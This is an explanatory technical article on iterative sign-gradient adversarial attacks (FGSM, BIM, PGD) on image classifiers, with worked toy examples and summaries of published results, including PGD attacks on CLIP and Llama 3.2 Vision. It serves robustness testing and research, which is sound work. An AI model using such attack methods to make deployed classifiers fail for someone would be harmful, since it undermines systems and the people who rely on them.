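# Iterative sign-gradient adversarial attacks: the perturbation bound, the step size and extra loss terms

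## What an adversarial attack on a classifier tries to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, it is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to see, which an image classifier mislabels even though it labels the original correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that didn't show ostriches until AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network of the time, labelled them "ostrich".

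Iterative sign-gradient attacks are algorithms for computing such alterations. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error, while the total change stays within a limit. The three standard versions are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step; the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many; and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many from a random starting point. Researchers use these attacks mainly to test classifiers. If an algorithm that needs little computation can find a tiny change that makes a classifier fail, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how it would perform against an opponent.

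### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A neural network first computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The network returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

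For example, a toy classifier sorts images with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, into the classes cat, dog and fox. The cat logit is 4x₁, the dog logit is 2x₂, and the fox logit is always 0. For an image with both pixels at 0.5, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. The classifier answers "cat", which we assume is correct.

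The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier did on this image. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave the true class, here −ln 0.665 = 0.41. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

An attacker who wants to cause errors can usually do so by maximising the loss, but a higher loss does not always mean an error. With three classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier is correct. A loss above ln 3 (1.10) means that the true class has less than a third, so another class has more and the classifier is wrong. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided between the other two classes.

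### The input gradient

The gradient of a function lists its slopes, one for each variable. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which the engineer adjusts to lower the loss over many examples while the data stays fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of one image to raise the loss. This requires the input gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, also computes the input gradient efficiently.

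In the toy classifier, the slope of the loss along x₁ is 4 × (0.665 − 1) = −1.34, and along x₂ it is 2 × 0.245 = 0.49. So darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. Training uses the slopes along the weights instead. At the same image, the slope along the weight 4 in the cat logit is (0.665 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.17, so a training step would increase that weight.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two gradients into a single formula. The inner part is the attack, which finds the change to each input that maximises the loss. The outer part finds the weights that minimise the loss on the changed inputs. The whole formula describes adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs to make it harder to fool.

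### What the attacker may change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, so the attacked input is x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the attack would be pointless, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit has to be strict enough that the correct label stays the same.

A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of δ. The max norm, also written ℓ∞, is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. A change can be small by one norm and large by the other. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Changing all of them by 4/255, four levels on the usual 256-level scale, gives a max norm of 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. A low limit on the max norm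 therefore allows faint changes everywhere but not a large change to a single coordinate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they declined to say which is best.

Sign-gradient attacks measure the perturbation in the max norm, so the attacker fixes a bound ε and may change each coordinate of x by at most ε in either direction. This confines the result to a box centred on x. The result must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Coordinate i may therefore take any value from the larger of 0 and xᵢ − ε to the smaller of 1 and xᵢ + ε. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, a pixel at 0.50 can move anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53, but a pixel at 0.99 can rise only to 1.

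The attack is then an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

where L is the loss and y the true label. In the toy classifier the loss always rises as x₁ falls and as x₂ rises, so the worst image in the box is simply the corner (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε). At ε = 0.1 that corner has logits 1.6, 1.2 and 0 and a loss of 0.63, and the answer is still "cat". At ε = 0.2 the logits are 1.2, 1.4 and 0, the loss is 0.93, and the answer is "dog". A real network has a far more irregular loss, and nobody can read off the worst point. That is why attackers need algorithms, and why the algorithms can miss.

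### Which wrong answer, and what the attacker knows

The problem above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and *minimises* the loss computed as though t were the correct answer. Targeted attacks are harder, and sometimes impossible. In the toy classifier, the fox logit is stuck at 0 and the other two logits cannot go below 0 while the pixels stay in range, so "fox" can tie at best. Some targets are harder than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. In some applications, only one direction of error matters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues gave the example of malware detection in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where a defender may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and very little about the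 reverse.

Computing an input gradient requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker without them can run the attack on a different model and hope that the target also misclassifies the result. An adversarial example that works on both models is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made adversarial digits against a simple linear classifier, and a network with two hidden layers misclassified 48.1% of them. The same network misclassified only 5% of digits with random noise more than twice as strong. But transfer is erratic. When digits were made against that two-layer network, with much smaller changes, another two-layer network misclassified only 6.6% of them.

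A transfer test is a weaker test of a defence than an attack that uses the network's own weights. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 64% against attackers who lacked its weights and 46% against attackers who had them. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers.

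### The smallest change and the worst change

There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem, and people often run them together. One fixes the bound and looks for the input inside it with the highest loss. FGSM, BIM and PGD do this. The other fixes the outcome, an error, and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the classifier giving a wrong label to x + δ, with every value between 0 and 1.

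Szegedy and colleagues started from this smallest-change problem, with the ℓ2 norm and a chosen target label. They could not solve it exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a constant c times the size of the change, plus the loss towards the target label. They did this with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS and searched over values of c for the smallest change that still worked, which took several full optimisation runs per image. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted adversarial examples in bulk for training and found that this took too much computation. Their FGSM needs only one gradient but does not look for the smallest change.

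In the toy classifier, the smallest change in max norm that brings "dog" level with "cat" lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 1/6 each, about 0.167. Going any further in that direction causes the error. An attacker with a fixed bound of 0.2 changes each pixel by the full 0.2, even though a smaller change would be enough, because the loss keeps rising after the label has flipped. The smallest change also depends on the norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is −0.2 on x₁ and +0.1 on x₂. The change to x₁ is larger because x₁ affects the cat logit more than x₂ affects the dog logit, so putting more of the change there keeps the ℓ2 norm smaller.

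If you know the smallest successful perturbation for every test image, you can work out the results for every fixed bound ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) give a formula in which the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack at bound ε equals the share whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Suppose five test images have smallest perturbations of 0 (the classifier already gets this one wrong), 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. Then 80% are classified correctly at ε = 0, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. Plotting these shares against ε gives a curve, and a test at a single bound gives one point on it. Curves for different models can cross, so their ranking can change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied the max-norm bound for ten ImageNet models, every model moved by at least two places in the ranking.

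### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, but it may be computed over a different total. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those. Robust accuracy is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The success rate is 600 out of 900, or 67%, if the tester attacks only images that the model originally got right. A tester who counts every wrong answer after the attack would report 70%. Carlini and colleagues remark that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified, so readers need to know the convention to convert one figure into the other. The measures differ further for a targeted attack, because a wrong answer other than the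 target counts as an error for the model but a failure for the attacker.

An adversarial example proves that the model fails at the perturbation bound used. If an attack finds none, the model may still be vulnerable, because a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so a low measurement is much more informative than a high one.

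Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, can have very low accuracy under attack. One such model, CLIP, can classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the similarity scores as logits and apply softmax and cross-entropy. They define the attack as maximising that loss under a max-norm bound, which is the same problem as stated above, and use PGD to solve it approximately. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), one version of CLIP with no added defence had an accuracy of 63.7% on clean images and 0.0% after 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.

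High accuracy under attack needs more suspicion than low accuracy, because the attack may have missed errors. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted white-box PGD on two models that answer questions about images. The accuracy of one of them, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, fell from 42.8% to 32.4% at ε = 4/255 but only to 37.4% at ε = 128/255. The larger box contains the smaller one, so on the same questions a perfect search would do at least as well at the larger bound. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, as the test used 500 questions and Fox and colleagues put the margin of error at 3 to 4 points. The clean score was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which they attribute mostly to their own set-up. Even so, PGD most likely missed errors at the larger bound, so the smaller drop there is poor evidence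 that the model is robust.

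## Why the attack uses only the sign of the gradient

The input gradient gives a slope for every pixel, and FGSM uses only the sign of each slope. For a single step under a max-norm bound, this is the best use an attacker can make of the gradient.

### Deriving FGSM

Let g be the input gradient at x. For small changes, the loss is close to a linear function:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every |δᵢ| stays at or below ε. The bound applies to each pixel separately, so a change to one pixel uses up none of the allowance of another. The attacker can therefore maximise each term alone. If gᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and the usual convention leaves the pixel alone. This gives

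δ = ε sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of g. The size of a pixel's slope affects how much the attacker gains by moving that pixel, but not how far to move it. Even a pixel with a tiny slope adds to the gain, and moving it doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move.

An ℓ2 bound gives a different best perturbation because the pixels share one budget, so moving one pixel further leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points along g. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, the gradient scaled to length ε, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂. This step keeps the relative sizes of the slopes. The sign in FGSM thus comes from the choice of norm, not from any property of neural networks. In optimisation theory, both steps are forms of steepest descent. *Provable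 Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2026) defines the sign method as normalised steepest descent with respect to the max norm.

Suppose an image has four pixels, the gradient of the loss is g = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.1), and ε = 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which increases the loss by an estimated 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36. To use the raw gradient instead, the attacker has to multiply it by 0.05 so that its largest entry fits the bound. The change is then (0.1, −0.05, 0.025, −0.005), and the estimated increase is 0.263, because the last three pixels change by much less than the bound allows. A step along g with the same ℓ2 length as the sign step, 0.2, would increase the loss by an estimated 0.459, but it would change the first pixel by 0.174, which exceeds the max-norm bound.

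These gains are estimates, because a real loss is curved. In the toy classifier with classes cat, dog and fox, the slopes at the starting image are −1.34 and 0.49, so FGSM darkens the first pixel by ε and brightens the second by ε. At ε = 0.2, the linear estimate of the gain is 0.37 and the true gain is 0.52. The slopes steepen to −2.41 and 0.97 along the way, but neither changes sign, so FGSM still reaches the corner of the box with the highest loss. It can miss the highest-loss point only if some slope changes sign inside the box.

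### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM as the product of a theory about why adversarial examples exist. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. They argued that networks fail because they are too linear. Their argument has four premises:

1. Inputs have limited precision. An 8-bit image stores nothing finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that.
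2. In a linear model with weights w, a perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ. Under a max-norm bound of ε the largest possible change is ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn if there are n inputs and the average weight has size m.
3. The max norm of the perturbation does not grow with n, but the change in the output can. With enough inputs, many changes that are individually negligible add up to a large one.
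4. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same kind of perturbation to work on them.

The attack can shift a model's output further when the model has more inputs. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the largest possible shift is 0.004 for a model with 100 inputs and 5.9 for one with 150,528 inputs, the number in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier can tolerate random noise of the same max norm and still fail under attack, because the noise's contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift for the larger model is about 0.015.

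However, the largest shift grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same. If the weights of a larger model shrink in proportion to 1/√n, for instance, the largest shift grows only with √n. The argument shows that a linear model can have adversarial examples when its input is large enough, but how severe they are depends on the weights that training produces.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their claim that neural networks behave almost linearly by pointing to how engineers build them. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with 0. Maxout networks use units that output the largest of several linear functions. Engineers choose these units because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. Even with sigmoid units, which flatten out at high and low values, they tune the network to stay mostly in the steep,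 nearly linear middle.

### The evidence from 2014

Logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, is the one case where FGSM is exact. Its loss depends on the input only through w·x + b, and FGSM moves that quantity by exactly ε‖w‖₁ in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

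On all ten MNIST digits at the same ε, an undefended softmax classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. An undefended maxout network had an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, an undefended convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

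On MNIST, ε = 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than the precision of a pixel, so the first premise does not justify it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range. In the demonstration closest to the theory, which used one ImageNet photograph and the image classifier GoogLeNet, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

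Two further comparisons support the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It misclassified 55.4% of its adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. They then tested other models on adversarial digits made for a maxout network. When a softmax classifier also misclassified a digit, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. This fits the idea that the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier, though the RBF network's agreement is also well above chance.

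### Does the path to an adversarial example stay linear?

A network of ReLUs is exactly linear within small regions of its input space, and its slopes change at the borders between them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented an algorithm that lists every border a straight line crosses. It follows the line through the first layer, marks each point where the input to a ReLU changes sign, and repeats this in the next layer for each resulting piece. They ran it on the line from a test image to the FGSM version that the network misclassified.

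The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear around the image. It usually crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. On one of the two image datasets, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, although the ratio was below 1 for about a quarter of the lines.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the argument doesn't need exact linearity, since crossing many regions would matter little if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them. So they also compared the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient in each region along the way. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

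The finding weakens the fourth premise, that networks are close to linear over the distance an attack covers. It does not affect the other three, because they concern the precision of inputs and the arithmetic of linear models. It also does not show that FGSM picks a bad direction. The increase in loss along the path is the average of g·δ over all the points on it, so FGSM raises the loss whenever the slope in its direction is positive on average. A gradient can double or triple without changing this, as the toy classifier showed on a smaller scale. An error of 250% could come from slopes that change size, sign, or both, and only a change of sign makes the FGSM step wrong for a pixel.

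But if the argument needs only that the loss keeps rising on average in the FGSM direction, then the fourth premise amounts to little more than the claim that FGSM works, and no longer explains why it works.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack were *more* linear, with up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input. If excessive linearity were the whole cause of adversarial examples, these networks should have been less linear. The formula for the attacker's gain on a linear function, ε‖g‖₁, suggests an explanation. Linearity makes FGSM's estimate accurate, but the gain depends on how steep the function is, so a linear function with a gentle slope is safe.

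### What changes when there are many steps

BIM and PGD, covered in the next section, repeat a small sign step of size α and clip the result to the ε-box. The derivation of FGSM doesn't establish that the sign step is best for these attacks, because it assumes that a single step must respect the bound. With many steps, the bound applies to the total change, so one pixel may move further than another in a given step.

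Suppose the gradient in the four-pixel example stays at (2, −1, 0.5, −0.1) throughout the box. With α = 0.01, sign steps reach the best corner after 10 steps and gain 0.36. Raw-gradient steps, scaled so that the first pixel also moves 0.01 at a time, gain only 0.263 after 10 steps, 0.326 after 20 and 0.352 after 40. They reach the same corner after 200 steps, when the last pixel reaches its bound.

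Taking the sign also makes the step size easier to choose. Doubling the loss everywhere doubles the raw gradient but doesn't change its sign. Raw gradients vary greatly in size from image to image and become tiny when the classifier is very confident, so an attacker who uses them has to find a suitable scale. With the sign, α is the distance each pixel moves in one step.

Yadav and colleagues studied a simplified language model in which ignoring the size of the gradient clearly helps. Each word in a vocabulary of d words has a score, and training adjusts the scores to match how often the words occur. A few words are common and most are rare. Ordinary gradient descent gives the rare words tiny updates, so their scores take very long to reach the right values. The sign method moves the scores of rare and common words at similar speeds. After T steps, the proven limit on the remaining error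 is proportional to d/T for gradient descent and, apart from smaller factors, to (log d)²/T for the sign method. This result is about training, but a pixel with a small gradient and its whole allowance still unused is in much the same position as a rare word.

### What the sign discards

The cost of taking the sign is the relative size of the slopes. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured it as the angle θ between the gradient and its sign:

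cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂).

The angle is zero only if all slopes have the same size. In the four-pixel example it is about 38 degrees. If the slopes of a large image followed a bell curve centered on zero, the angle would be about 37 degrees, however many pixels there were.

The sign step's wrong angle does no harm if the best point is a corner of the box, since the step moves toward a corner. It can do harm when the loss peaks inside the box. For example, if the loss for a single pixel is highest at a change δ of 0.033, sign steps of 0.02 take δ from 0 to 0.02, then to 0.04, then back to 0.02, and it keeps alternating between those two values. If the loss is −(δ − 0.033)², an attacker who steps by a quarter of the gradient halves the remaining distance each time. With several pixels, overshooting in some also changes the slopes of the loss for the others.

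### Three replacements for the sign

Cheng and colleagues multiply the gradient by a factor ζ and move the image by αζg before clipping it to the ε-box. One of their two ways to choose ζ gives the step the same ℓ2 length as the sign step. In the four-pixel example, a single step of this kind is (0.174, −0.087, 0.044, −0.009). Clipping the first pixel's change to 0.1 leaves a gain of 0.310, below the sign step's 0.36. In an attack of many steps, α is much smaller than ε, so a pixel with a steep gradient can move further than α for several steps before it reaches the bound.

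The other way sorts the coordinates by the size of their gradient, from smallest to largest, and chooses ζ so that the coordinate at position K moves by exactly α. Coordinates with smaller gradients move less, and those with larger gradients move more. For attacks on ordinary models, K is 120,000 out of 268,203, so more than half of the coordinates would move further than under BIM until clipping stopped them.

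In *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the simplest raw-gradient version of PGD, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed number γ, adds the result to the image and clips. They chose γ by trying values on a separate set of images. They also trained a small neural network to choose a new γ for each image and step. Most of their tests combined γ with momentum, a common addition that makes each step follow a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one alone.

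*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, December 2025) starts from the fact that the sign of a slope is the slope divided by its own size, gᵢ/|gᵢ|. The paper replaces |gᵢ| with the square root of the average of gᵢ² over all steps so far, which turns PGD into AdaGrad, an established optimisation method. The "matrix" in the title is a diagonal table of these averages, one for each pixel.

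Suppose a pixel's slope is 2 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. The sign method moves the pixel by α both times. AdaGrad divides 0.1 by √((4 + 0.01)/2) = 1.42, so its second move is 0.07α, before a further reduction that applies to every step after the first. The smaller move makes sense if the slope has shrunk because the pixel is near a peak. Flat and steep pixels still move at similar speeds, as they do with the sign method, but a pixel slows down when its own slope falls. AdaMI, a variant for attacks with momentum, averages the squares of the running sum instead of the slopes, and gives more weight to recent steps.

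The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the percentage success rate of the sign-based attack, then that of its replacement. The sources use different bounds, datasets and models, so the figures are comparable only within a cell.

| Source | Change to the attack | Model used to compute the attack | Another model, by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | BIM to equal ℓ2 length | 100.0 → 100.0 | 29.4 → 41.9 |
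| Cheng and colleagues | BIM to factor set by K | 100.0 → 100.0 | 29.4 → 48.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Momentum attack to raw gradient, untargeted | 99.1 → 99.8 | 88.8 → 92.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Momentum attack to raw gradient, targeted | 82.6 → 90.5 | 44.7 → 53.6 |
| Tao and colleagues | BIM to AdaGrad | 99.6 → 99.8 | 20.6 → 21.4 |
| Tao and colleagues | Momentum attack to AdaMI | 100.0 → 100.0 | 36.8 → 38.4 |

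Untargeted sign attacks already succeed almost every time on the model that supplies the gradient, so replacing the sign can barely improve their success rate there. Targeted attacks succeed less often, and in the test by Yuan and colleagues, using the raw gradient raised their success rate by 8 points. Most of the other improvement is in how well the attacks transfer to other models.

Part of the large transfer gains that Cheng and colleagues report may come from longer steps rather than a better direction. They kept α at a tenth of ε for both methods, but their method's steps can change many pixels by more than BIM's do. They also chose K by its success against some of the models on which they report results. With momentum, the version with equal ℓ2 length had almost no advantage. They attribute this to clipping, which affects most pixels in that case.

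Yuan and colleagues have better evidence that direction matters, because their method succeeded more often with slightly smaller changes. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8 brightness levels, the average change to a pixel fell from 5.47 to 5.38 levels in the untargeted attack shown in the table. Their theoretical explanation for the better transfer is less convincing. It builds on an earlier finding that perturbations transfer better when the effect of each pixel depends less on the others. In the proof, they treat the sign step as the raw gradient multiplied by a much larger number. This changes only the length of the step, not its direction, so the proof cannot show that the raw direction is better than the sign direction.

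One of their side results fits the FGSM derivation. When trained against a single classifier, the network that chooses γ learned to make γ as large as possible. The attack then succeeded more often against classifiers with known weights but transferred much less well to others. With a very large γ, clipping moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to its bound, where an FGSM step of size ε would also put it.

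The gains from the adaptive matrix are small. Tao and colleagues used 1,000 images, so a success rate of about 37% has a standard error of 1.5 points, roughly the size of the improvement from 36.8% to 38.4%, but the improvement recurs across most of the models they tested, which makes pure chance less likely. AdaMI did worse than the momentum attack it replaces on the measure they used for image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), at 34.6 against 30.3, although they say that their method keeps the changes inconspicuous. A lower FID means that the altered images are statistically closer to the originals.

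Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges to the highest loss in the box, which sign steps can fail to do even on simple functions. The proof assumes that the loss is concave in the box, curving downwards everywhere like a single hill. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the box is small, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found many changes of slope over similarly short distances, which is a reason to doubt it.

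All the direct attacks in the table are on undefended models, where the sign already works. A better direction would help most in a direct attack on an adversarially trained model, where sign attacks often fail, but Cheng and colleagues tested such models only with transfer attacks.

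## Taking many small steps and staying inside the bound

FGSM's single step can move a pixel past its best value if the gradient changes sign along the way. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The variants in this section change where BIM starts, how it stays within the perturbation bound, or which gradient it follows.

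### The BIM update

BIM starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

One repetition goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ, not at the clean image.
2. Replace each slope with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip to the ε-box. Lower any pixel above xᵢ + ε to that value, and raise any pixel below xᵢ − ε to that value. Here xᵢ is the clean value, so the bound applies to the total change and not to each step.
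5. Clip to the pixel range in the same way, with limits of 0 and 1.

Steps 4 and 5 together are a projection: they move the image to the nearest allowed point. Projection is easy here because the squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel, so the attacker can correct each pixel separately. The two clips can be done in either order because both ranges contain the clean value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at 0.99 and keeps rising goes to 0.998 and then to 1.006, which clipping lowers to 1. The pixel then stays at 1, having changed by about a third of ε.

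A toy loss shows what the shorter steps gain. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, with ε = 1 and no limit on the pixel range, and let

J(a, b) = a − a² + b.

The slope along a is 1 − 2a, and the slope along b is always 1. At the clean image both slopes are 1, so FGSM goes straight to (1, 1), where J = 1. BIM with steps of 0.25 does better:

| Step | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
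| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 (clipped from 1.25) | 1.25 |

After the second step the slope along a is 0, so a stays at 0.5 while b rises to its bound. From the fifth step on, clipping holds b at 1. The final value of J, 1.25, is the highest in the box. BIM reaches this maximum exactly only because 0.5 is a multiple of the step size. With steps of 0.2, a would eventually alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, and J would be 1.24.

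On a real network, several steps can reduce accuracy far more than one. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 90.3% on clean images and 95.1% under FGSM, but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. They explain that the network had overfitted to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

### Aiming at the least likely class

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them close relatives, so an untargeted attack can succeed merely by making the classifier take one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, such as taking a dog for an aeroplane. They therefore added a targeted version of BIM that aims at the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the clean image. With that class written as y_LL, the update is

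xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α sign(∇L(xₜ, y_LL))).

The minus sign is there because a targeted attack lowers the loss.

In the toy classifier with logits 4x₁ for cat, 2x₂ for dog and 0 for fox, fox is the least likely class at the starting image. Darkening either pixel raises the probability of fox, so the attack darkens both. At ε = 0.2 it reaches (0.3, 0.3), where the logits are 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and the classifier still outputs "cat". The untargeted attack changes the output to "dog" at the same bound.

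### How BIM compared with FGSM on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class attack against the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They varied ε from 2 to 128 on the 256-level brightness scale. The two iterative attacks moved each pixel by one level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which was enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the box.

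FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest values of ε. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost 0 at ε = 128. BIM caused more errors than FGSM below ε = 48 but stopped improving at larger values. The least-likely-class attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small values of ε.

FGSM's success at the largest bounds means little, because changes that large also make the picture unrecognisable to people. Still, the FGSM image lies in the same box that BIM searches, so BIM must have missed some images that the model misclassifies at those bounds.

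It also missed errors at smaller ones. In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues took 102 random images for each attack, then printed and photographed the attacked versions. The table gives the network's accuracy at ε = 16 and the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly once photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
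|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack caused almost every digital image to be misclassified, so nearly every box contained an adversarial example, yet BIM failed on more than a quarter of its images. Its implementation may be partly responsible. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran BIM against the same architecture at the same ε, and the network misclassified all 1,000 of their images. Their success rate was also close to 100% with steps of one level, so the step size does not explain the difference. BIM's failure to improve above ε = 48 may therefore not be a general property of the method.

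The ranking of the attacks reverses when the images are printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this is because iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

### Random starts: from BIM to PGD

PGD is BIM started from a random point. The attacker adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel, clips to the pixel range, and then proceeds as in BIM. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two methods this way. Many papers use the names interchangeably, however, so a reader has to check the starting point to know which attack a paper used. Mądry and colleagues give the BIM update as the formula for PGD and mention the random start only in the text. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial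 Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) calls the two methods "almost" equivalent and points out that "projected gradient descent" normally means a method that follows the raw gradient, whereas this attack follows its sign.

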